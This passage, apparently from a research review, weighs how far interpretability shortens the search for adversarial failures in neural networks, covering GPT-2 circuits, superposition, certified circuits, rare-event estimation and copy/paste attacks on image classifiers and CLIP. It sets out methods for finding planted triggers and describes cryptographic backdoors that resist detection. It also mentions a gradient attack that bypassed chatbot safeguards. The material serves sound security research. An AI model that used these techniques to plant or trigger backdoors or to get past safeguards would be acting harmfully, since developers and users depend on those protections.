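Without the circuit, a tester could find a failure by trying random strings. The model's accuracy on randomly generated strings was 99.99%, so about one in 10,000 fails, and 30,000 random strings would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At a million strings a second, testing every string of up to 20 brackets (about two million) would take two seconds, and testing every string of up to 40 (about 2.2 trillion) would take 25 days. The circuit might save time in working out what the failures have in common, or in finding kinds of string that the random generator rarely produces.

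For that purpose, the explanation has to be right in its details, and the evidence that it is right is mixed. The researchers tested it by swapping internal values between strings that should be interchangeable if the explanation is true. On a scale where 100% means the swaps did no harm and 0% means the output became unrelated to the input, the main claims scored between 88% and 93%, and the most detailed version scored 72%. In the test of that version, the model did worse than a constant guess based on how many strings are balanced, by the usual measure of error, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Other researchers have shown that transformers can solve bracket tasks with very different internal arrangements, including nearly random attention patterns, so an attack designed for one trained classifier might well fail on another.

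### Predicting attacks from overlapping features

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation than the task-specific ones above. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then have to overlap, so changing one feature also affects how the network represents others. Stevinson and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks exploit this interference, and that the arrangement of the directions predicts which attacks will work.

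They tested this on a small artificial task. The input consists of several groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input into fewer numbers than there are classes, and then computes a score for each class. Write $W$ for the matrix that does the compressing and $v_j$ for the direction that represents class $j$. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ grows by

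$$(v_k-v_j)^\top W\delta.$$

For a change of fixed size, this is largest when $\delta$ is proportional to $W^\top(v_k-v_j)$. The strongest attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class vectors, even if that number is evidence for neither class.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes many small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes compressed into 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes compressed into 30, while random changes scored about 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it kept the directions separate, and 1,000 attempts produced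 no adversarial examples.

The close agreement is unsurprising. In this simple network the formula is exactly the gradient of the lead, so we would expect a gradient attack to follow it. The geometry explains why the attack works, but it doesn't reveal attacks that a gradient attack would miss.

Its more useful prediction is that attacks should transfer between two networks with the same arrangement of feature directions, even if one arrangement is rotated, because rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged. The researchers tested this with 7 classes and 2 dimensions, varying how strongly the input features were correlated in the training data. With uncorrelated features, separately trained networks ended up with different arrangements, and 18% of attacks transferred. When each feature tended to occur with one partner, 32% transferred. When all the features followed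 a common cyclic pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 94% transferred. An attacker who knew how the features in a target's training data were correlated could use this to judge whether attacks on their own copy of the network were likely to work on the target. If they could query the target, though, they could try the attacks directly. Another group has since reproduced the main results from these toy networks.

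The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added a narrow layer before the output to force the classes to overlap. In one test that allowed only small changes to each pixel, 52% of attacks transferred between separately trained models when the layer had 2 dimensions, compared with 42% when it had 10. The models with 2 dimensions were also somewhat easier to attack. But with 10 dimensions, where the classes don't need to overlap, attacks allowed five times as much change per pixel still reduced accuracy to about a tenth of its normal level. Overlap between the classes in the added layer therefore can't explain most of the model's vulnerability, although overlap between features in earlier layers might contribute.

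The researchers also built an attack from a network's mechanism without using gradients. They trained the network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It learned to represent each number by sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, and to combine these using the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. To attack it, the researchers added waves at the same frequencies to the representation of one number. For the sum 0 + 0, a change of size 0.22 was enough to make the network fail, compared with 0.17 for projected gradient descent, 0.97 for altering a single entry, and 2.04 for noise.

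The attack based on the explanation worked much better than noise, though not quite as well as the gradient attack. It also required access to the weights to identify the frequencies, and gradient attacks did not transfer at all between networks that had learned different frequencies. The failures also lie outside the task itself. The network correctly adds all 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, which anyone could test in a moment. The attack feeds in mixtures of numbers that an ordinary user couldn't enter.

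### Where circuits and models disagree

Researchers usually measure how well a circuit matches the model by averaging over many prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked instead for the prompts where the match is worst. They tested the GPT-2 small circuit for predicting names and two others. The second circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

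For each circuit, they ran the model on a million pairs of prompts, taking the activity inside the circuit from one prompt and everything else from the other. They measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. In the stricter version of the test, the second prompt could be any prompt for the same task. In the milder version, it had to share details with the first, such as the place and the object, as in the original circuit studies.

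| Circuit | Average, any second prompt | Worst, any second prompt | Average, matched prompts | Worst, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about one in 6,800. So the name circuit does reasonably well on average with matched prompts but very badly on a few. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to somebody. The model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob".

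Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. A breakdown by object gives this some support. But four of the ten worst cases in the stricter test involve a basketball, as many as involve a kiss, so romance is probably not the whole explanation. The circuit for years was much more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases in the stricter test, its top prediction matched the model's, and the largest divergences occurred, as expected, with years such as 94 that leave few valid answers.

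The model gets the necklace example right but the circuit gets it wrong, so anyone searching the isolated circuit for failures would find another false alarm. Such a mismatch is also a sign that other parts of the model can still produce the right answer when an attack disables the circuit. Whether this matters depends on the circuit, and the test for years suggests that some explanations are much safer to rely on than others.

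Sampling can put an upper limit on how common such mismatches are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a formula for the number of prompts needed. With 1,049 independent samples, for instance, a tester can calculate a level of divergence and be 95% confident that at least 99% of cases stay below it. Up to 1% of cases could still exceed that level, and an attacker can search for them.

### Guarantees over a whole region

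A proof can cover cases that no sample includes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a way to find circuits that provably match the model throughout a region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of some chosen ones. If $f_G$ is the full model and $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else fixed, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

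for every input $z$ in the region, where $\delta$ is a tolerance they choose.

A region of this kind contains too many images to test one by one, so Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, and use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. Starting with the full model, they try removing one component at a time and leave it out if the proof still succeeds.

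They compared these circuits with others found by the same procedure but checked only on sampled inputs. On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sample-checked circuits matched the model throughout the region. All of the certified circuits did, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 19 components instead of 16, but took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

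With such a guarantee, an attacker could search the small circuit and know which results carry over to the model. If each of the circuit's scores is within $\delta$ of the model's, the gap between two scores can differ by at most $2\delta$ between the circuit and the model. So if the circuit ranks a wrong class above the right one by more than $2\delta$, the model must get that input wrong too. A tester could also rule out failures in a region by showing that the right class leads by more than $2\delta$ in the circuit throughout it. When the lead is smaller than $2\delta$ either way, they have to run the model to see whether it fails.

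Hadad and colleagues offer a second guarantee, about the components outside the circuit. With the circuit's input fixed, those components can behave as they would on any input in the region without moving the output more than $\delta$ from the model's normal answer. When this guarantee holds, an attacker could concentrate on changes that affect the circuit itself.

A tester who only wants to know whether a region contains failures can usually run a verifier directly on the full model, which is the most studied use of verifiers. Certifying a circuit means analysing the full model together with a copy of the circuit, which is unlikely to be easier. The extra work makes sense if the tester wants to run many more checks on the smaller network or to understand why the failures occur.

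A certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside its region. Small changes to an image are a much narrower class than the edits an attacker might make to a sentence, and the GPT-2 circuit diverged from the full model when a sentence repeating a name was added to the input. A certificate doesn't show that the circuit is the only explanation, either. Hadad and colleagues describe a tiny network whose output always equals its second input. One component computes this alone, but two others also compute it together, so either set would pass a perfect test. An analyst who found only the pair might design an attack against components that the network can do without.

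Hadad and colleagues have so far applied the method only to small image classifiers, and they acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Researchers studying circuits in language models still have to rely on samples of prompts.

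## What theory says about when internal knowledge shortens a search

Interpretation breaks even once it has saved as much searching as it cost, and how much it saves depends on how rare the failures are. If an attacker draws inputs at random and each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, finding a failure takes $1/p$ tries on average. Someone who understands the mechanism can pick inputs that succeed with a higher probability $q$, and needs only $1/q$ tries. If each try costs $c$, an understanding that costs $C$ pays for itself with a single failure if

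$$C < c\left(\frac1p-\frac1q\right).$$

For the repeated-name attack on GPT-2, $p$ is 11.9% if the tester adds a sentence about a randomly chosen person, and $q$ is 23.4% if the tester knows to mention the indirect object. This knowledge reduces the average number of tries from 8.4 to 4.3, which saves about eight seconds on the laptop that ran 300 such prompts in ten minutes. Even an explanation that made every try succeed would have saved only 7.4 tries, because the blind search takes only 8.4.

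Internal knowledge saves far more when failures are rare. If $p$ is one in a billion, an attacker with the same $q$ of 23.4% needs about four tries instead of a billion. A billion tries would take 63 years on that laptop. Even weak knowledge that raises the chance of success only to one in a million saves 99.9% of the tries.

It may also be wrong, as the explanation about cryptographic keys seems to have been. Say it has a chance $r$ of being right, and the attacker tests $m$ inputs based on it before going back to blind search. If $m$ is large enough for a correct explanation to produce a failure, the attempt is worthwhile on average when

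$$C+mc < \frac{rc}{p}.$$

An explanation with a 1% chance of being right is worth up to ten million tries when the model fails on one try in a billion, but less than a tenth of one try when it fails on 11.9% of tries.

Nobody knows the failure rate $p$ before finding a failure. After $N$ tries without one, an attacker can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/N$, but that doesn't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from zero. A reasonable compromise is to search blindly until the search has taken as much effort as the analysis would, then start the analysis. If the analysis works and informed tries take little effort, the attacker uses at most about twice the effort that the better method alone would have taken.

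### Near misses

The analysis so far assumes that an unsuccessful try teaches the attacker nothing. In real searches, attackers often learn from near misses, and this can matter as much as the rarity of the failure they are looking for.

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular sequence of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3$, or $1.25\times10^{14}$, possible sequences. If only the complete trigger has any visible effect, the attacker has to try them one by one, which takes up to about 4,000 years at a thousand tries a second.

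Now suppose each correct token raises a score the attacker can see, such as the probability of the hidden behaviour. The attacker can work through the three positions one at a time, trying all 50,000 tokens in each and keeping the best. This takes at most 150,000 tries, or two and a half minutes, even though the trigger is as rare as before. If the score rises only once two tokens are right, the attacker needs about 2.5 billion tries, which takes a month.

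Knowledge of the internals could shorten this search if the model adds up evidence for each trigger token in its activations and changes its output only when the total passes a threshold. Somebody who knew which internal total to watch could then find the trigger in minutes, rather than the 4,000 years the search takes using outputs alone. That saving would justify a great deal of analysis. Whether models store triggers this way is an empirical question, and contests to find planted triggers provide some evidence.

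The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to predict what neural networks will do, uses a similar example in *Competing with sampling*. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability $10^{-18}$. Measuring this by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition separately with about three million samples in total.

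Knowing the probability of a failure does not give an attacker an input that causes it. If each of the three conditions depends on a different part of the input, the attacker can satisfy them one at a time and join the parts. If all three depend on the whole input, the attacker learns how rare the failure is but is no closer to producing it.

Another of the organisation's examples is a program that takes 100 bits of input but uses only the first ten. Suppose one setting of those ten bits causes a failure. A blind tester will find it after 1,024 random tries on average, and a tester who knows which bits matter will need about 512, so the knowledge saves little. But the informed tester can check all 1,024 settings and be certain that no other failure exists, whereas the blind tester would have to check $2^{100}$ inputs to be as sure. Casper and colleagues' defence of interpretability, that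 it can supply evidence of absence, applies well to this case.

### How much gradients save

With the weights, an attacker can compute a gradient for about the cost of two queries. Without them, an attacker who sees exact scores can estimate it by changing one input number at a time. If $f$ is the score and $e_i$ stands for a change to the $i$-th number alone, then for a small step $h$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h}.$$

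An input of $d$ numbers requires $d+1$ queries, one for the original input and one for each change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating its gradient this way takes about 75,000 times as much computation as calculating it directly.

Attackers can often manage with a rougher estimate. If they measure the slope along $m$ random orthogonal directions, the best direction they can construct is typically about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times as steep as the true gradient. For the image, 1% of the queries gives a direction a tenth as steep. This is one reason black-box attacks do better than the full query count suggests.

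The same calculation limits how much output gradients can help. Any attack that uses only the gradient of a visible score could also run on queries, with roughly $d/2$ times the compute. That factor can decide whether an attack is practical, but it is far smaller than the factor of 800 million between the two trigger searches above. Where the score is flat, its gradient is zero and helps no more than queries do.

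The ceiling applies when an attacker can change the input by tiny amounts and the model returns precise scores. Whether it applies to text is less clear, because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount. An attacker can use queries to measure the exact effect of every single-token replacement, which a gradient only estimates, but this takes about a million queries for a 20-token prompt.

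The ceiling also doesn't apply to gradients of quantities inside the model, such as the total evidence for a trigger. Queries can't measure these quantities at all. An attacker with the weights can compute their gradients with little compute, but first has to know which of the many internal quantities has a gradient worth following, which takes some interpretation.

### A limit from software testing

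Software engineers have long had to choose between quick random tests and slower tests that require analyzing the program. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) worked out how long the analysis can take before random testing is more efficient.

They divide a program's possible inputs into classes in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. A random tester draws inputs uniformly and may hit the same class many times. Their idealised systematic tester tests exactly one input from each class, in random order, but takes $c$ times as long per test. The goal for both is to cover classes that together contain a share $x$ of all inputs.

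The reasoning is easiest to follow with $k$ classes of equal size. After $n$ random tests, the chance of having missed a given class is $(1-1/k)^n$, or about $e^{-n/k}$. Random testing therefore needs about $-k\ln(1-x)$ tests to cover the share $x$. The systematic tester needs $xk$ tests at a cost of $c$ each, and the two break even when

$$c=\frac{-\ln(1-x)}{x}.$$

To cover 90% of inputs, a systematic test may cost at most 2.6 times as much as a random one. For 99% the limit is 4.65 times. When the classes differ in size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper bound that depends only on $x$:

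$$c\lesssim\frac{1}{ex-ex^2}.$$

At 90% this gives a bound of 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41 milliseconds. At 99% the bound rises to 37, or 370 milliseconds, because a random tester keeps drawing inputs from classes already covered and needs many tests to reach the last few.

With 10,000 classes, the systematic tester covers 90% of inputs in 9,000 tests and can spend at most 31 extra milliseconds on each. That leaves less than five minutes for analysis in total, which is very little by the standards of interpretability research.

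Böhme and Paul also compare how many errors each method finds in a fixed time. In one example there are 1,000 equal classes, 15 of them contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, the random tester has found about eight errors and the systematic tester six. After 1,600 units, each has found 12, and from then on the systematic tester has found more.

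These limits do not apply directly to attacks on neural networks. Böhme and Paul explicitly exclude methods that look for a single failing input, which is what many attackers want. Their systematic tester has information about the boundaries between classes but not about which classes contain errors. A circuit is supposed to indicate where the model is likely to fail, so in that respect the limits are too strict for interpretability.

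In another respect, the analysis is too generous to the systematic tester. It assumes that the inputs in each class either all fail or all succeed, and nobody has a way to divide a language model's inputs so neatly. When the indirect object is repeated, GPT-2 fails on 23.4% of prompts, so one test from even this fairly well understood group would usually miss the problem. The analysis also assumes that a given input always produces the same result, which is true of a language model only if it picks its words without randomness.

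The sizes of the classes matter too. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, systematic testing could take much longer per test and still be more efficient than random testing when a few classes were huge and very many were tiny. If a model's failures are mostly in such tiny classes, random tests will keep missing them, and a time-consuming analysis is easier to justify.

A mixed strategy is probably the part of their work that carries over best. The tester starts with random inputs and records how long each new discovery takes. Discoveries become rarer at a roughly exponential rate, so the tester can fit a curve and predict the wait for the next one. Once that wait is longer than a systematic test would take, the tester switches to systematic testing. In 24,000 simulations, this strategy did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both. Zhang and colleagues followed a similar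 order when they collected GPT-2's errors before using the circuit to explain some of them.

### Failures that nobody can find efficiently

Cryptographic proofs show that some failures are beyond the reach of any practical search. These proofs concern backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody plants in a model and can switch on with a secret change to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key for altering any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

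They prove several results about who could discover this, all concerning efficient observers, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Model | What the observer has | What no efficient observer can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries to the original and the backdoored version | Find a single input on which the two differ | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
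| Classifier trained on random Fourier features | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Tell whether the classifier has a backdoor | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids are hard |
| Random network with one hidden layer | The same | The same | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph is hard |

Random Fourier features are wave-like functions of the input with randomly chosen frequencies, and the training method fits a simple classifier on top of them. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions like those in the table, although nobody has proved them.

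The guarantee for arbitrary classifiers covers only observers who submit inputs and read outputs. Under that guarantee, black-box search is hopeless even for an observer who can compare the model with a clean copy. Seeing some altered inputs doesn't enable the observer to produce a new one. Somebody who reads the weights might notice a suspicious mechanism, so internal access can reveal that something is wrong when queries can't.

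For the two specific kinds of model, even complete access to the weights doesn't help. An efficient analysis can't raise $q$ meaningfully above $p$, so under the break-even rule it isn't worth doing, however little effort it takes. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a hypothetical training method that produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. They conclude that if somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, every input would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original.

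Detecting a backdoor and triggering it are separate problems. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues described backdoors for transformer language models that use cryptography to prevent a defender from triggering them, even with full access to the weights. They acknowledge that someone who examines the weights may be able to detect these backdoors. An analyst might therefore find and understand the circuit but still be unable to produce a single failing input. The repeated-name attack is nearly the opposite case, since the failing inputs were easy to produce and the analysts did not fully understand them.

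A developer can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it, which can disrupt the secret change that triggers the backdoor. This works only if the developer knows roughly how large that change can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies backdoor defence for whole classes of functions, assuming that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the class is rich enough to allow obfuscation, which is rewriting a program so that its code no longer reveals how it works.

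The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses the same worry. Most cryptographers believe that a strong form of obfuscation is possible, in which no efficient analysis of a program's code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If somebody could obfuscate a model's weights this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to follow the model through training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

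All of these results are about the worst case, and in most of them somebody has hidden the failure on purpose. They rule out a method that finds every failure in every model. They provide little evidence about failures that arise by accident during ordinary training, where nobody has a reason to remove the clues that could guide a search.

### Estimating a failure without finding it

Someone who can't find a failing input may still be able to estimate how common such inputs are. The standard example is SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but the probability that a random input will do so is easy to estimate. It is about one in $2^{256}$, because the function behaves as if its outputs were random.

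Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use this example to argue that knowing how a computation works can sometimes succeed where search must fail. They tested both approaches on small transformers with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words, they estimated how often the model would rank a particular token first. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

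Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare token. They use gradients to draw promising tokens more often, then correct for this by weighting each success by $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the input's probability in the original distribution and $Q(x)$ is its probability in the new one. One method treats each position in the input separately. The other adapts the gradient attack that bypassed chatbots' safeguards in 2023, and takes a random walk through inputs by replacing one token at a time.

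Wu and Hilton's main alternative uses the activations just before the output. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if the two parts were independent. From 65,536 activations it can form about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to give a nonzero estimate for an event with a probability of one in a billion, even if none of the original inputs produced it.

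Both gradient-based searches gave better estimates than the method based on activations, which in turn beat a simpler extrapolation and plain sampling. The search that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The experiment comes close to comparing gradients with internal representations on equal budgets, but it scores estimates of probability, which matter more to a developer than to an attacker, and neither approach used a circuit.

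The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and the search methods often returned zero because they had found no example. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

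Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They use a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also test a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion.

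This task is also a trigger search, with a score that rises in steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others, including both searches, on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method did better than the new one because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer.

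However, the new method explores activations drawn from a fitted distribution. An attacker would still have to search for text that produces the activations it finds, and there may be none. Parulekar and Liu trace some of the method's worst underestimates to a poor fit between the fitted distribution and the model's real activations.

After Wu and Hilton's study, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, tried to estimate average behaviour without any samples. Its conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that for any network, some method can use the weights and a suitable explanation of their structure to estimate average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The intuition is that a person who knows how something works should never do worse by choosing what to check than by checking at random.

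Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, present an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including averages, correlations and more complicated relationships between several numbers. It then uses the weights to work out how each layer changes that description, through to the output. For networks of fixed depth and sufficient width $n$, they prove that the algorithm can reach a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling.

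In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm kept its typical error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling 5,695 times would almost certainly miss such events.

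Random networks have learned nothing, though, so they contain no circuit to find and no trained behaviour to attack. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees don't extend to trained networks, and when they used the algorithm to train one small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, which it describes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest also uses random networks, and AIcrowd, which runs it, calls the extension to trained networks "remarkably hard".

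The explanations the organisation has in mind are also very different from a circuit diagram. They could be as large as the network itself and as incomprehensible to a person, because only an algorithm would have to read them. The organisation hopes that finding such an explanation would take no longer than training the model did. That could make $C$ in the break-even rule as large as the whole cost of training, which only a developer worried about very rare and very serious failures would have reason to spend.

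## Image classifiers: attacks designed from neurons, and planted triggers

Researchers were designing attacks from a network's internals before anyone traced the name circuit in GPT-2. In a copy/paste attack, the attacker pastes part of one ordinary photograph into another, and an image classifier changes its label for the whole picture. A person would see the pasted object and still give the original label. The attack takes no computation once the attacker knows what to paste, so the hard part is choosing the object.

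### Baseballs and sharks

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) chose the objects by looking at what a network's neurons respond to. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, they studied InceptionV1, which won a 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran a million of these photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They then laid the activations out on a map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and, for each cell, generated a picture that would produce its average activation.

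To compare two classes, they kept only the activations that counted towards either one. When they compared grey whales with great white sharks, one picture on the shark side looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. With a larger baseball, the answer became baseball.

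They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the label to the intended one about 40% of the time, rising to 50% when they could choose the best corner and size. They also pasted patches of random noise to check that the attacks did more than cover part of the animal. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that noodles in the corner of a picture made the network mistake a frying pan for a wok 45% of the time, and some other attacks worked up to 93% of the time.

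The noodle and baseball attacks exploit different flaws. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, which someone could check by looking through the photographs. But that search would not reveal any connection between baseballs and sharks.

Carter and colleagues conceded, much as Wang and colleagues did three years later, that a different approach would probably find such patches more systematically and that patches optimised with gradients work far more reliably. But they also pointed out that the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them.

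A search without the atlas would have been easy to run. Someone could cut out one object from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and paste each object into 20 photographs of grey whales, which would take 20,000 runs of the network. An object that produced "great white shark" in two photographs out of five would stand out. The atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to compute, and then someone has to study it. As with the repeated name in GPT-2, the interpretation mainly supplied the idea of what to try.

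In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas designed copy/paste attacks from a different kind of explanation. They described a neuron by a logical combination of labels, such as "water but not blue", that matches the parts of images where the neuron is active. If a neuron supports a particular class, an attacker can use its description to find unexpected objects that would activate it. These attacks were also small demonstrations and had to be designed by hand.

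### Finding the same attacks automatically

Researchers can also find the object by running an attack, without inspecting any neurons. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They used the classifier's gradient to adjust numbers inside the generator until its picture, added as a patch to many photographs, made the classifier give a chosen wrong label. Gradient attacks on the pixels themselves usually produce patterns that mean nothing to a person, but a generator tends to produce things that people can describe.

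One of these patches made ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, label bees as flies. The patch contained coloured circles, so the researchers tried pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence that it was a bee to 97% confidence that it was a fly.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the step from coloured circles to a traffic light. Their method, SNAFUE, generates ten patches as before, then searches 265,457 ordinary images for those that produce the most similar activations in the classifier, which makes it a representation-level attack. It tests the closest 300 and keeps the ten that work best.

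They used SNAFUE to repeat all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three of them from the activation atlases. It found working patches in every case. Most resembled the objects that earlier researchers had found by hand, and some were new. This is strong evidence that those attacks didn't depend on anyone understanding the neurons. However, they had to give SNAFUE the class to attack and the wrong label to aim for, whereas researchers had first noticed the baseball by looking at the atlas.

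They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 patches it selected, 6.9% produced the intended label on at least half of the test photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class. Some of the results make sense in hindsight, such as a patch of young children changing the label of a tandem bicycle to "tricycle". Others are stranger, such as red and orange cars producing the label "fiddler crab". The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. For 100 pairs of a clothing class and a traffic class, only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

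SNAFUE takes much less computation than brute force for a single pair of classes, but not for all pairs. Each attack takes about 20,000 gradient steps to make the synthetic patches and 15,000 runs of the classifier to test the 300 candidates. If a gradient step takes as much computation as two runs, the total is equivalent to roughly 56,000 runs, excluding the generator's computation. Testing all 265,457 images on 50 photographs would take 13.3 million runs. But the classifier scores all 1,000 labels on every run, so one brute-force search would cover every possible wrong label for the photographed class. Brute force therefore takes less computation for an attacker interested in more than about 240 wrong labels. Trying each image on one photograph first and dropping the unpromising ones would reduce its computation much further.

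### Written labels that fool CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, is a model trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one of them responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Dollar signs drawn over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

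A handwritten label on an object often had the same effect. To measure how often such attacks succeed, the researchers printed a word eight times, always in the same positions, on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the words, the classifier they built on CLIP labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports these results, among others:

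| Text added | Wrong label it should produce | How they found the text | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | reading neurons | 95.4% | 7.59% |
| shark | great white shark | trying class names | 62.2% | 8.33% |
| meow | Siamese cat | reading neurons | 46.5% | 8.44% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | reading neurons | 36.4% | 6.99% |

The researchers found the texts in two ways. They looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular words, which gave them "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs. They also ran a brute-force search of the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks, which gave them "shark", "pizza", "rifle", "radio", "iPod" and "library". The brute-force search found twice as many attacks as looking through the neurons did, although they don't say how long either method took.

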